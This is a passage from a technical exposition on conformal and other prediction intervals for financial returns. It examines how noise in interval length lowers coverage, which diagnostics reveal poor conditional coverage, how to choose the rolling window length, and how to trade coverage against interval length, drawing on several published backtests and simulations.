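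Adaptive intervals tend to be shorter on average because the standard deviation is a concave function of the variance. In the two-state market, pooling all days gives a variance of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.58%, while the average of the two standard deviations is 1.5%. In *Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models Using Historical Data*, Hendricks (1996) applied twelve methods to 1,000 random currency portfolios. At the 95% level, risk estimates from the latest 50 days were 2% below the average of the twelve methods, and estimates from 1,250 days were 5% above it. Hendricks suggests concavity as a possible reason for this small difference.

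Judging methods by average coverage and average length nevertheless rewards too little adaptation. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes the field's gold standard as the smallest possible length with coverage above the nominal level. In the two-state market, the ideal interval does not meet that standard. Lengths of 3.83 points on calm days and 6.04 on turbulent days have the same average as the ideal interval, 4.93, but raise average coverage to 90.7%. Extra length catches more returns on calm days, when returns are more concentrated near the interval's limits, so moving length from turbulent days to calm ones raises average coverage without adding average length. Coverage is then 94.4% on calm days and 86.9% on turbulent days, and the spread of lengths falls from 1.64 to 1.11. A method that beats its rivals on both averages may therefore do so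 by covering fewer returns when risk is high.

### What noise costs

Suppose the return is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the interval extends a distance h on either side of the mean. The interval contains the return with probability C(h) = 2Φ(h) − 1, where Φ is the normal distribution function. This curve flattens as h grows, because the limits move into regions where returns are rarer. Shortening an interval therefore loses more coverage than lengthening it by the same amount gains. From h = 1.645, where coverage is 90%, a 28% cut in length lowers coverage to 76.4%, while a 28% increase raises it only to 96.5%. A method that chooses between these two lengths at random, with equal probability, has an average coverage of 86.4%.

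More generally, let the half-length be h(1 + e), where e is random noise with mean zero and standard deviation r, unrelated to the return. A second-order expansion of C gives

expected coverage ≈ C(h) − h³ φ(h) r²

where φ is the normal density. At the 90% level, h³φ(h) is 4.45 × 0.103 = 0.459. Noise of 28% then costs 0.459 × 0.28² = 3.6 percentage points of coverage, and noise of 15% costs 1.0 point. The same formula applies when volatility changes, provided that the noise is proportional to the ideal length, because coverage depends only on the ratio of length to volatility.

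In the S&P 500 backtest with a 250-week window, the ordinary and leave-one-out conformal methods produce intervals with average lengths of 4.88 and 4.72 points, a difference of only 3%, but the ordinary method's lengths vary more relative to their average. If all the variation in length were noise, the ordinary method would need intervals 13% longer than noise-free ones to restore 90% coverage, and the leave-one-out method would need intervals 3% longer.

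Both losses are calculated assuming that none of the spread is adaptation to volatility. If half of the variance followed volatility correctly, the losses would be half as large. Heavy tails also reduce them: for a Student-t distribution with six degrees of freedom, the loss from 28% noise is about 2.9 points.

The backtest shows no sign of the larger loss. Even allowing for its slightly longer intervals, the ordinary method should have had about four fewer hits than the leave-one-out version in 271 weeks, but it had two more. That six-hit difference from the expected result is too small to show that the ordinary method's extra variation in length was useful.

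### Simulations in which all variation is error

The simulations by Dai and colleagues avoid the ambiguity because they use errors with constant variance. In their first model, the next value is the sine of the current value plus a random error:

next value = sin(current value) + error

The second model replaces the sine with 0.8 × log(3 × (current value)² + 1). The errors have a variance of 1 and are either normal or drawn from the heavier-tailed Laplace distribution. The current value affects only the centre of the ideal interval. With normal errors, the ideal 95% interval is always 3.92 long, so the spread of ideal lengths is zero and any variation in a method's lengths is error.

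The table gives results for the first model with normal errors, 250 observations and a nominal level of 95%. Coverage spread is the standard deviation of conditional coverage over the 1,000 simulated series. The last column shows the result of the noise formula for each method's average length and spread, assuming every interval is correctly centred.

| Method | Average length | Length spread | Average coverage | Coverage spread (points) | Coverage predicted from lengths |
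|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 4.16 | 0.82 | 94.8% | 2.6 | 94.6% |
| Leave-one-out conformal | 4.10 | 0.45 | 95.0% | 3.2 | 95.5% |
| Bootstrap | 3.75 | 0.45 | 92.6% | 3.7 | 93.3% |
| Leave-one-out bootstrap | 4.72 | 0.40 | 94.9% | 5.4 | 97.9% |

The ordinary conformal method has the most variable lengths but the least variable coverage, and the leave-one-out bootstrap has the opposite combination. The contrast between the two conformal methods also appears in other settings. In all 40 combinations of model, error distribution, sample size and nominal level that Dai and colleagues report, the ordinary method has a larger spread of lengths and a smaller spread of coverage than its leave-one-out version.

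Both results can hold because coverage cannot exceed 100%, so a few very long intervals add a lot to the length spread but very little to the coverage spread. Suppose 96% of one method's intervals have length 4.0 and the other 4% have length 8.0. With normal errors, coverage is 95.4% for the shorter intervals and almost 100% for the longer ones. The length spread is 0.78, but the standard deviation of coverage is only 0.9 points. Suppose half of another method's intervals have length 3.65 and half have length 4.55. The length spread is only 0.45, but coverage is 93.2% for the shorter intervals and 97.7% for the longer ones, a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

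The ordinary conformal method produces a few very long intervals, which form a heavy upper tail in its histogram of lengths. This happens because the method adds each candidate value to the data when testing it, so the candidate helps determine its own position in the estimated distribution. If few past values followed a value like the current one, the candidate's own weight pulls its position towards the middle, and even an extreme candidate looks ordinary.

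If the other positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the test at the 95% level cannot reject any candidate unless the total weight of the past values is at least 19 times the candidate's. Below that threshold, the interval extends to the edge of the grid of candidates. Dai and colleagues suggest a grid that runs from minus to plus the largest absolute value in the data. The leave-one-out version removes the candidate's own weight, so it rejects extreme candidates even when comparable observations are scarce.

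The very long intervals therefore tend to occur when the forecaster has little relevant data. The extra length counts entirely as error when compared with the ideal interval, which assumes that the true distribution is known, but it is a sensible precaution for someone who has to estimate that distribution. The leave-one-out method uses the same limited data but produces a shorter interval, which may miss badly. This probably explains much of its larger coverage spread.

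The last row of the table shows poorly placed intervals, a fault that no statistic about length can detect. The leave-one-out bootstrap's intervals vary little in length and are long enough to cover about 98% of outcomes, but they cover only 94.9%. An interval of that length would have to be off-centre by about 0.7 standard deviations of the error to lose that much coverage.

Dai and colleagues recommend the leave-one-out conformal method to users who want to balance coverage that is too high against coverage that is too low. They argue that the histograms of its conditional coverage are more concentrated around the nominal level, but the standard deviations in their tables are smaller for the ordinary method. Both can be true if the leave-one-out method's coverage is usually closer to 95% but occasionally falls far below it, since a few very low values can greatly increase a standard deviation.

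The simulations suggest that estimation error alone could produce spreads as large as those in the S&P 500 backtest. With 250 observations and a nominal level of 90%, the simulated spread of interval lengths was between 22% and 53% of the average length for the ordinary conformal method, depending on the model and the errors, and between 10% and 22% for the leave-one-out version. The S&P 500 ratios of 28% and 15% lie within these ranges. The comparison is rough because the simulated series are independent of one another, while the estimation windows in the backtest overlap almost completely.

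### The distribution of lengths

The first check on a backtest is to look at the interval lengths, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends starting with a histogram. A table of the median, the 95th and 99th percentiles and the maximum gives much the same information. Either one shows whether a method's lengths all vary moderately or are steady on most dates with an occasional very long interval. With 271 dates, however, the 99th percentile depends on the three longest intervals, which may all come from one episode.

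A plot of interval length against time also shows the order in which the lengths changed. Intervals that lengthen after a large return and then shorten gradually are probably following volatility. An isolated spike in length after a quiet week more likely reflects an estimation problem.

If a method uses random numbers, the forecaster can measure part of the noise in interval length by running the method several times on the same data. *Conformal prediction with local weights* (2023) does this for a deliberately randomised method and finds that, in one application, a single run could make an interval 10% to 20% wider or narrower than its typical width. Ordinary bootstrap intervals also vary between runs, but less. Dai and colleagues used 250 bootstrap draws per interval in their simulations. For normal errors and a 95% level, estimating two quantiles from 250 draws gives the length a standard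 deviation of about 0.24. This noise accounts for roughly a quarter of the variance behind the plain bootstrap's spread of 0.45, and using more draws would remove most of the noise.

### Coverage by length

*Improving Conditional Coverage via Orthogonal Quantile Regression* (Feldman, Bates and Romano, 2021) shows that if conditional coverage is correct on every date, hits are independent of interval length. As a second check, the forecaster can therefore sort the dates by interval length, split them into a short half and a long half, and compare coverage in the two halves. Another option is to compute the correlation between interval length and hits, with 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss.

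Whether the short or the long intervals miss more often helps to identify the fault. If lengths vary at random, short intervals miss too often and long ones too rarely. If the method reacts too weakly to volatility, the long intervals miss too often, because the method issues them in turbulent markets and they are still too short. The table shows both patterns in the two-state market, along with the correlation between length and the absolute size of the next return.

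| Method | Coverage, short intervals | Coverage, long intervals | Correlation of length with hits | Correlation of length with absolute return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal lengths (3.29 and 6.58) | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0 | 0.39 |
| Too little adaptation (3.83 and 6.04) | 94.4% | 86.9% | −0.13 | 0.39 |
| Length chosen by coin toss | 74.5% | 94.9% | 0.28 | 0 |
| Lengths reversed | 58.9% | 99.9% | 0.51 | −0.39 |

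When intervals adapt too little to differences in dispersion, correcting this can increase the spread of their lengths. Feldman and colleagues trained a neural network to produce 90% intervals for artificial data in which a 20% minority had more dispersed outcomes. With ordinary training, coverage was 80% for the majority and 68% for the minority, and the average lengths were 1.55 and 6.45. They then added a penalty for dependence between an interval's length and whether it contained the outcome. Coverage rose to 86% and 83%, with average lengths of 1.62 and 9.33. The minority's coverage improved more and its intervals lengthened more, so the spread in length due to the difference between the groups rose from 1.96 to 3.08.

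Comparing coverage between the shorter and longer halves of the intervals could have shown whether the variation in length in the S&P 500 backtest was mostly noise. If the ordinary conformal method's 28% variation were normally distributed noise, its coverage would be about 79% in the shorter half and 95% in the longer half. With 271 weeks, the standard error of the difference is about 4 points, so a 16-point gap would be easy to detect. For the leave-one-out method, the expected gap would be about 8 points, or roughly two standard errors. Dai and colleagues' table does not divide the hits by interval length, but anyone who reruns the backtest could do so in a few lines of code.

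Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, point out two limits of such checks. First, each group needs enough data, which is a serious constraint at the 95% level, where 271 dates produce only about 14 misses. Second, low dependence between length and hits does not prove that conditional coverage is correct. An interval of fixed length shows no dependence even if its coverage differs greatly between calm and turbulent days. Noise and too little adaptation can also cancel out, because they push the correlation in opposite directions.

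Braun and colleagues propose a more general test. They train a classifier to predict hits from everything known when the interval was issued, and compare its predictions with a constant forecast equal to the nominal level. If the classifier does better on data it has not seen, conditional coverage is wrong. The size of its advantage gives a lower bound on the error, because a better classifier might detect more of it. Their procedure assigns observations to training and test sets at random, which suits independent data. For returns, the forecaster should train on earlier dates and test on later ones.

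For skewed returns, it helps to count misses below and above the interval separately within each length group. *Asymmetric conformal prediction with penalized kernel sum-of-squares* (2026) warns that local coverage measures that ignore which side a miss falls on may fail to identify the better of two intervals when the noise is asymmetric. It also notes that intervals with similar average widths often differ greatly in local coverage.

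### Length and the size of later returns

The correlation between interval length and the next absolute return shows whether intervals lengthen at the right times, but not whether they lengthen by the right amount. In the two-state market, the correlation is 0.39 both for the ideal lengths and for lengths that adapt too little, because rescaling the variation leaves a correlation unchanged. Checking coverage separately for each interval length reveals the difference.

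Even the ideal interval has a correlation well below 1, because a turbulent day can still end with a small return. Hendricks makes the same point about value-at-risk and reports correlations for all twelve methods. He also measures how much each estimate fluctuates, using the annualized standard deviation of its daily percentage changes. The last column compares the estimates' average sizes after he rescaled each method to cover exactly 95% of outcomes. All results are averages over the 1,000 portfolios for 1983 to 1994.

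| Method (95% level) | Annualised fluctuation | Correlation with absolute outcome | Size at equal coverage, relative to the twelve-method average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights, 0.94 | 91% | 0.23 | −1% |
| Exponential weights, 0.97 | 47% | 0.22 | −2% |
| Exponential weights, 0.99 | 16% | 0.17 | −2% |
| Moving average, 125 days | 19% | 0.16 | −1% |
| Historical simulation, 125 days | 40% | 0.14 | 0% |
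| Moving average, 1,250 days | 2% | 0.01 | +2% |

The first method uses the RiskMetrics weights, and the next two react more slowly. The steadiest method's interval lengths are almost unrelated to the size of later outcomes, so its stability is a weakness. But more fluctuation does not always make the intervals more informative. Changing the weight from 0.97 to 0.94 nearly doubles the fluctuation but raises the correlation only from 0.22 to 0.23. Historical simulation fluctuates twice as much as the moving average over the same 125-day window and has a slightly lower correlation. Much of its extra movement is probably noise, since its estimate depends on a few extreme observations while the moving average uses all 125.

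The differences in size at equal coverage are small, and Hendricks warns that the results do not provide suitable standard errors. The 1,000 portfolios all contain the same eight currencies, so they are not independent. The rescaling also uses the outcomes, so a forecaster could not have applied it at the time.

The same check is useful outside finance. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) applies it to approximations of computer models, where researchers can calculate the true error at each point. One of its two conformal methods produced interval widths that were essentially uncorrelated with the error. The other produced widths that varied more and correlated positively with the error, though less strongly than those from a bootstrap method.

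### The cost of very long intervals

If a user's costs are proportional to interval length, occasional very long intervals matter only because they raise the average. In the example, the 4% of intervals that are twice as long as the rest raise the average length from 4.0 to 4.16. A bank that must hold enough capital to cover the lower limit every day faces a much larger cost, because the longest intervals double its peak requirement.

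Noise in interval lengths also hurts an investor who tries to keep risk constant by sizing positions in inverse proportion to interval length. If each interval is equally likely to be 28% too short or 28% too long, the position is 39% too large on about half the days and 22% too small on the rest. A single interval of twice the proper length makes the investor sell half the position and buy it back the next day, paying trading costs twice although the risk never changed.

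Average coverage counts a very long interval as a hit like any other, and the hits from a few overlong intervals can offset misses on other dates. The interval score includes the interval's full length, so it reflects the excess, but a few such intervals have little effect on an average over hundreds of dates.

Dai and colleagues suggest that an interval with too much coverage may be better in practice than one with too little, even if it is slightly longer. This is reasonable for a risk manager when a miss costs much more than idle capital, but the argument is weaker for intervals that are too long to help the user make decisions.

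Capping interval length could seriously reduce coverage on real returns. In the constant-variance example, cutting every interval of length 8.0 to 5.0 would lower average coverage by only 0.05 percentage points. But the GARCH intervals that kept their coverage on the S&P 500 in early 2020 were about three times as long as usual. A cap at twice the usual length would have shortened many of them when the extra length was needed.

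## How does window length change the conclusions?

Backtest results can depend as much on the window length as on the forecasting method. Quantile estimates from a short window are noisy because they use few returns, while those from a long window are outdated because many of the returns come from before the market changed. Window length also determines which dates the forecaster can score, so two windows can give different results even if neither produces better intervals.

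### Noise and staleness

As an earlier example with 20 returns showed, noise lowers coverage even if the market never changes. If returns are independent and normal, and the forecaster issues the mean of the last w returns plus or minus 1.645 times their standard deviation, the coverage of this 90% interval is exactly

P( |t| < 1.645 / √(1 + 1/w) )

where t follows a Student-t distribution with w − 1 degrees of freedom. It comes to 87.5% for w = 20, 89.5% for w = 100 and 89.8% for w = 250.

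Errors in individual intervals are much larger than these averages suggest. The estimated standard deviation has a typical relative error of 1/√(2w), or 16% for w = 20 and 7% for w = 100. At the 90% level, a 1% error in length changes coverage by about a third of a percentage point, so conditional coverage is typically off by 5.4 points for w = 20 and 2.4 for w = 100. Ranking past errors instead of assuming a normal distribution increases the typical deviation, to 3.1 points with 100 ranked errors.

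The error from stale data, by contrast, grows with window length. Suppose volatility has risen each day by 0.1% of today's level. The returns in the window are on average half a window old, so the estimated standard deviation is too low, and a longer window makes it lower still. The table gives both errors as a percentage of the correct interval length, and the last column combines them as the square root of the sum of their squares.

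| Window | Typical noise | Shortfall from staleness | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15.8% | 1.0% | 15.8% |
| 50 | 10.0% | 2.5% | 10.3% |
| 100 | 7.1% | 5.0% | 8.6% |
| 250 | 4.5% | 12.2% | 13.0% |

The best window is close to 100 days. If volatility rose half as fast, the best window would be about 160 days, so the best window lengthens when volatility changes more slowly, but less than proportionally.

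Cai and Juhl (2023), in *The distribution of rolling regression estimators*, show that a rolling regression estimates the average of the coefficients over its window, not their current values. They describe the choice of width as a compromise between bias and variance. Their examples also show that long windows can produce false persistence when independent data have a steadily rising mean. If the mean rises by two standard deviations over the fitted data, the estimated coefficient from regressing each value on the previous one tends towards 0.25 instead of zero.

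The usual error bands on a plot of rolling estimates are too narrow for checking whether the market has changed, because people notice the largest deviation anywhere on the plot. For a window that holds a tenth of the sample, Cai and Juhl's 95% band extends 3.50 standard errors on either side of the estimate, compared with 1.96 for the usual band.

### A bound on the coverage error

Halkiewicz turns the trade-off into a formula for conformal intervals. The window in question is the calibration window m, while the forecasting model itself uses the whole history. The interval's half-length is the smallest of the m latest absolute errors that is at least as large as a share 1−α of them. For a record of T observations, the distance between actual and nominal coverage is at most

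(f_max / f_min) × √( 1/(4m) + 8A/m ) + f_max × B + L × (m/T)^β + ( 4 f_max × r + η )

The four terms correspond to four sources of error:

1. The first is noise in the quantile. Here f_max and f_min are the highest and lowest densities of the errors near the quantile, and A measures how strongly errors on different dates depend on each other. Dependence increases the noise.
2. The second comes from an approximation in the proof, which treats the estimated quantile as a linear function of the share of errors below the true one. B shrinks roughly like m^(−3/4), faster than the first term, so it hardly matters in large samples.
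3. The third is drift, or staleness. L measures how fast the distribution of errors changes and β how smoothly. With β = 1, the possible change is proportional to the time elapsed.
4. The fourth is the cost of an imperfect forecasting model. With probability at least 1 − η, every error in the window lies within r of the error that an ideal point forecast would have made. This term does not depend on m.

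The bound is loose. For 338 independent errors from a record of 6,216, with equal densities, β = 1 and L = 1, the noise term is 2.7 percentage points and the drift term is 5.4, but ranking 338 independent errors typically adds only 1.6 points of noise to coverage. The formula is more useful for showing how the error scales with m than for predicting its size.

### The window of order T^(2/3)

With β = 1 and dependence that fades quickly, the part of the bound that matters for choosing m is

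Γ/√m + L × m/T, where Γ = (f_max / f_min) × √(1/4 + 8A).

The first term falls as m grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives Γ/(2m^(3/2)) = L/T, and hence

best m = ( ΓT / 2L )^(2/3)

The best window length grows like T^(2/3), where T is the length of the record, and the coverage error shrinks like T^(−1/3). If the record is eight times as long, the best window is four times as long and the bound on the coverage error is half as large.

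In general, the exponent is 2β/(2β + 1), and nobody observes β. For 6,216 observations and a constant of 1, the rule gives a window of 79 if β = ½, 338 if β = 1 and 1,083 if β = 2.

Only the ratio L/T enters the formula, which is the speed of change per observation. Moving the start of a daily return record from 2000 back to 1950 does not change how fast volatility moves this month, so L must rise in proportion to T to describe the same market, and the best window stays the same. Adding old data to a real series therefore differs from the setting the rule describes, in which a longer record means slower change from one observation to the next.

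Halkiewicz also argues that no procedure can improve on the T^(−1/3) rate for all processes of this kind. That cannot be right as stated, because a forecaster could issue an interval covering every possible return with probability 90% and an empty one otherwise, and coverage would be exactly 90% for any process. Engle and Manganelli warned about similar random limits. The claim needs to be restricted to intervals that someone might use.

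### The rule on real data

Halkiewicz tested the rule on six series at a nominal level of 90%, using the interval score to choose m for each series. The results below are for one-step forecasts from an autoregressive model. WIG20 is an index of large Polish companies, and VIX is an index of expected US stock volatility.

| Series | T | T^(2/3) | Chosen m | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
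| US inflation, monthly | 471 | 61 | 258 | 89.8% |
| US unemployment, monthly | 517 | 64 | 212 | 89.4% |
| S&P 500 returns, daily | 6,216 | 338 | 17 | 88.9% |
| VIX changes, daily | 6,451 | 347 | 17 | 89.0% |
| WIG20 returns, daily | 6,451 | 347 | 17 | 88.3% |
| European electricity load | 7,333 | 377 | 1,748 | 90.3% |

None of the chosen windows is within a factor of three of T^(2/3). For the three financial series, 17 was the smallest window tried, and the score was still improving as the window shrank, so the best value may be lower. The stated search range, 0.10 to 4.0 times T^(2/3), also does not match the table, because it would start at 34 for the S&P 500 rather than 17.

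A single series cannot test the exponent, because the constant in front of T^(2/3) is unknown. Halkiewicz therefore also regressed the logarithm of the chosen window on the logarithm of T for 93 series from the M4 forecasting competition, ranging in length from about 20 to 9,000 observations. The theory predicts a slope of 0.667. A regression with one constant for all the series gave 0.776, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.710 to 0.841, which excludes the prediction. Allowing a different constant for yearly, quarterly, monthly, weekly and daily series gave 0.614, with an interval from 0.424 to 0.805.

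The second result is compatible with the theory, but also with many others. The interval contains both 0.5 and 0.8, the exponents for β = ½ and β = 2, and the separate slopes ranged from 0.24 for weekly series to 1.48 for quarterly ones. The search range is a more serious weakness. It was itself a multiple of T^(2/3), so picking windows from it at random would also produce a slope of about two-thirds.

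The evidence for dropping old errors in general is better. Using only recent errors gave a lower interval score than using the full history in 31 of 36 comparisons across series, models and horizons, with a median improvement of 12.3% among those 31. This somewhat exaggerates the advantage of using recent errors, because the window appears to have been chosen by searching over 30 windows on the same data. The full history did better in the other five comparisons, all from the monthly economic series at the shortest horizon, where the errors change slowly and extra data help more.

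### Why daily returns favoured so short a window

In the formula, stronger dependence between errors raises A and therefore Γ, which makes the best window longer because the forecaster needs more errors to get the same precision. Halkiewicz argues the opposite, attributing the choice of 17 to volatility clustering on the grounds that strong dependence favours shorter windows while the distribution of errors drifts slowly. However, Halkiewicz's own results for slowly fading dependence give longer windows, in agreement with the formula.

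In the formula, only a large L can shorten the window that much. Γ is at least 0.5, so a best window of 17 in a record of 6,216 requires L to be at least 22. The distribution of errors would then have to shift by about 6 percentage points in 17 days, which a 13% change in volatility is enough to cause. In the GARCH example from the first section, a single return of −4% raised volatility by 41% overnight. Fast-changing volatility is therefore a much more likely cause of the short window than strong dependence.

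Even this reading goes beyond the theory, because the bound concerns average coverage. In a stationary GARCH process, volatility changes every day, but the distribution of returns averaged over all possible histories is the same on every date. L is therefore zero, and the bound is tightest for the longest possible window. The best window under the interval score is different, because the score rewards intervals that widen when volatility is high and narrow when it is low.

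For the financial series, the short window improved the interval score but not average coverage, so comparing coverage alone would have given no reason to prefer it. For the WIG20, switching from the full history to a window of 17 errors moved coverage further from the 90% target, from 89.1% to 88.3%, and barely changed the average interval length, but the interval score fell from 4.77 to 3.99. On average over the S&P 500 and VIX, coverage went from one point too high to one point too low, and the score fell from 4.99 to 4.25. The scores improved because the intervals widened and narrowed at better times.

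A memory of 17 days also has a precedent in RiskMetrics, whose weights give the data in the variance estimate an average age of 1/0.06, or about 17 days.

A forecaster who models volatility separately has much less need for a short window. A variant of the conformal method ranks errors divided by forecast volatility, as filtered historical simulation does with returns. If only volatility changes, these scaled errors do not drift, and Halkiewicz's bound favours using all of them. The published tests provide little evidence about this prediction. The autoregressive model produced no volatility forecast, so the variant gave the same intervals as the plain method. With a GARCH model, the variant's intervals were marginally narrower.

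Volatility models also need long windows because log-volatility is so persistent. Barigozzi and Hallin (2019), in *Generalized Dynamic Factor Models and Volatilities*, forecast intervals for the shares in the S&P 100 by estimating common movements in both returns and log-volatilities. They find that reliable estimates require a large sample because the model must include correlations at long lags, and their application uses about 1,000 daily observations. In historical simulation, a single window determines both the shape of the distribution and its current scale, but a GARCH forecaster can use years of data to estimate the shape and the coefficients while still using last week's returns to set the scale.

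### Ranks in a small calibration window

The S&P 500 coverage of 88.9% with 17 errors follows from the ranking rule. Since 90% of 17 is 15.3, the rule picks the 16th smallest error. If the errors are exchangeable, the next one is no larger than the 16th with probability 16/18, or 88.9%. Volatility usually changes little over 18 days, so this is a good approximation. Picking the largest error instead would give 17/18, or 94.4%, so no choice among 17 errors gives exactly 90%.

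The usual conformal rule takes 90% of m + 1 instead of m before rounding up. The difference is negligible for long windows and large for short ones:

| Calibration window m | Expected coverage, 90% of m | Expected coverage, 90% of m + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| 17 | 88.9% | 94.4% |
| 19 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 20 | 85.7% | 90.5% |
| 60 | 88.5% | 90.2% |
| 338 | 90.0% | 90.3% |

Under the first rule, adding one error to a window of 19 lowers expected coverage by more than four percentage points. Short windows of different lengths therefore differ in effective nominal level as well as in how much past data they use. The forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing values of m for which rounding has little effect, such as 19, 29 or 39 at the 90% level.

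Higher nominal levels also need longer windows. Under the usual rule, a finite interval requires a window of at least 9 errors at the 90% level, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. Aich and colleagues rank only 60 errors, so they had to omit their one-sided conformal forecast at the 99% level, which would have required the 61st error in the ranking.

Even a correct expected coverage leaves a lot of noise. For independent errors, the conditional coverage of an interval based on the k-th smallest of m errors has a standard deviation of

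√( k(m + 1 − k) / ((m + 1)² (m + 2)) )

This is 7.2 percentage points for the 16th of 17 errors. At the 95% level it is 3.3 points for 40 errors and 2.7 points for 60.

Aich and colleagues tested TCP with calibration windows of 40 and 60 errors on the same 1,448 dates, keeping the total window at 252 observations. The shorter calibration window had a better interval score on the S&P 500 (6.74 against 7.12) and gold (6.12 against 6.32), but a worse one on Bitcoin (28.97 against 27.98). The rule picks the second-largest of 40 errors and the third-largest of 60, so two extreme days are enough to lengthen the intervals with the shorter window, instead of three. Extreme days also drop out 20 observations sooner. Both changes should help when volatility rises and falls quickly. However, the shorter calibration window left 212 observations for fitting the quantiles instead of 192, so the comparison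 doesn't fully isolate the effect of calibration length.

### Windows scored on different dates

With a longer estimation window, scoring starts later, so the results for two windows differ partly because they cover different market periods. In the weekly S&P 500 backtest by Dai and colleagues, moving from 100 to 250 weeks drops the 150 weeks from late 1989 to late 1992, and the leave-one-out conformal method's average interval length at the 90% level fell from 5.26 to 4.72 percentage points. The change in dates alone could explain this entire difference. If the two windows would have produced equally long intervals on the 271 dates they share, the 100-week intervals must have averaged 6.24 points over the first 150 weeks. That is a third longer than in the later weeks, which is plausible for a period that included the Gulf crisis and a recession.

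Aich and colleagues varied the total window length of TCP, using 60 calibration errors and a nominal level of 95%. They warn that the comparison does not separate the effect of window length from that of the evaluation dates.

| Window | Dates scored | S&P 500 coverage | S&P 500 length | S&P 500 score | Bitcoin score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,600 | 95.1% | 5.51 | 7.43 | 28.57 | 6.22 |
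| 252 | 1,448 | 95.2% | 5.21 | 7.12 | 27.98 | 6.32 |
| 500 | 1,200 | 94.8% | 5.38 | 7.34 | 27.09 | 6.61 |

At face value, the best window is 252 observations for the S&P 500, 500 for Bitcoin and 100 for gold. The S&P 500 ranking is fragile because, judging by the average spacing of the dates, the backtest with 500 observations begins around late February 2020, almost exactly when the pandemic crash began. It leaves out the quiet year before the crash but includes most or all of the crash.

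A rough calculation shows that the difference in test dates could change which window scores better. With the 252-observation window, TCP's average score was 29.0 on the 55 dates from February to April 2020 and 6.25 on all the others. The 500-observation backtest omits the first 248 dates of the 252-observation backtest. If TCP with the shorter window averaged less than 6.04 on those 248 dates, its average on the other 1,200 would be above 7.34, and the longer window would have the better score. An average below 6.04 is quite possible for a year calmer than most.

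The shortest window also limits the model to very simple decision trees. Of its 100 observations, 60 go to calibration and 40 to fitting the trees. Each final group in a tree must contain at least 20 observations, so a tree fitted to 40 can split the data only once. The shortest window's poor score on the S&P 500 may reflect these simple trees more than the age of the data.

The remedy, as with the weekly backtest, is to score every window only on the dates that the longest one can forecast, which are the last 1,200 in the study by Aich and colleagues. The 100-observation version would lose 400 dates, a quarter of its evaluation sample, but pairing the scores by date would make the comparison more precise overall.

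Testing every window length on the same dates makes the comparison fair only for the period those dates cover. If that period is calm, long windows will tend to look good because little of their data is out of date. Adding a longer window later would also shift the starting date for all the others, so the window lengths to be compared have to be fixed in advance.

### Searching over windows

Reporting only the best of many windows is still a problem when all the windows are evaluated on the same dates. If five windows are each tested at the 5% level, the probability of at least one rejection by chance is between 5% and 25%. It is near 5% when the windows give nearly the same results and rises toward 25% as their results differ more.

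Rossi and Inoue compute the test statistic for a range of window lengths, take either the average or the largest value, and compare it with critical values that account for the search across windows. A researcher can use the average to test whether a method predicts well for most windows, or the largest value to test whether it predicts well for at least one.

In *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation* (2012), Peter Hansen and Allan Timmermann examined a closely related choice, the date on which estimation ends and evaluation begins. They found that searching over this date can make standard tests reject far too often. False findings are most likely when the evaluation sample is short, while tests have more power when it is long. Searching over window lengths without common evaluation dates also means searching over starting dates, so it combines both problems.

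These tests address whether a method has predictive ability, but a forecaster still has to choose a window. In *Rolling window selection for out-of-sample forecasting with time-varying parameters* (2017), Atsushi Inoue, Lu Jin and Barbara Rossi propose choosing the window that minimises an estimate of the expected squared forecast error when the model's coefficients change over time. Squared error suits point forecasts, and its natural counterpart for intervals is the interval score, which Halkiewicz uses.

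Halkiewicz proves that a window chosen by its score on a separate stretch of data does nearly as well as the best in the list of candidates. The extra loss shrinks faster than T^(−1/3), provided the separate stretch grows in proportion to the record. The guarantee only compares the chosen window with the other candidates, so the choice can still be poor if all of them are too long. A choice at the edge of the list, such as 17 for the S&P 500, suggests that the list should be extended.

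The choice of window length can also be part of the rolling procedure. On each date, the forecaster compares the candidate windows' scores over, for example, the previous 500 dates and issues the interval from the window with the best score. Every choice then uses only past data, and the backtest measures the performance of the whole procedure, including any poor choices of window. However, the procedure tends to pick a long window at the end of a calm spell, just before a short one would be useful.

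Tuning the window may matter less than choosing the method. Aich and colleagues tried eight settings of TCP and its feedback version with a total window of 252 observations, and the S&P 500 scores ranged from 6.74 to 7.12. On the same dates, GARCH with Student-t errors scored 6.14 and filtered historical simulation scored 5.99, so even the best of the eight settings would not have changed the ranking.

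### After a structural break

Halkiewicz's theory assumes smooth drift, so it does not cover sudden, lasting changes, such as the end of a currency peg. In *Selection of estimation window in the presence of breaks* (2007), Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed that keeping some data from before such a break can give better forecasts than discarding it all, because the reduction in noise may outweigh the bias.

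The same reasoning applies to interval length. Suppose a break occurred 50 days ago and volatility before it was 10% lower than now. Using only the 50 new returns gives a typical error of 10% in the estimated volatility. Adding 50 older returns makes the estimate about 5% too low on average but reduces the random error to 7%, for a combined error of 8.6%. Adding 200 older returns gives a combined error of 9.1%, which is still better than using none. But if volatility before the break was half its present level, adding just 50 older returns makes the estimate 21% too low, so it is better to use only the new ones.

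In practice the forecaster has to estimate the date and size of the break, and these estimates are poorest just after it, when they matter most. Pesaran and Timmermann therefore also proposed choosing the window by its recent forecasting performance, or averaging the forecasts from several windows, which avoids relying on one break date. But averaging interval limits from several windows does not preserve the nominal level, so the forecaster has to check the coverage of the combined interval separately.

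## Which forecast is better when one covers more and the other is shorter?

In Aich and colleagues' comparison on gold futures, at a nominal level of 95%, the rolling conformal method TCP covered 94.3% of returns with intervals that averaged 4.74 percentage points in length. GARCH with Student-t errors covered 92.9% with intervals that averaged 3.94 points. Choosing between them requires deciding how much longer the intervals may be for a given gain in coverage.

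### The shortest interval with adequate coverage

The usual rule avoids setting a rate of trade-off between coverage and length. The forecaster discards every method whose coverage is below the nominal level, then picks the remaining method with the shortest average interval.

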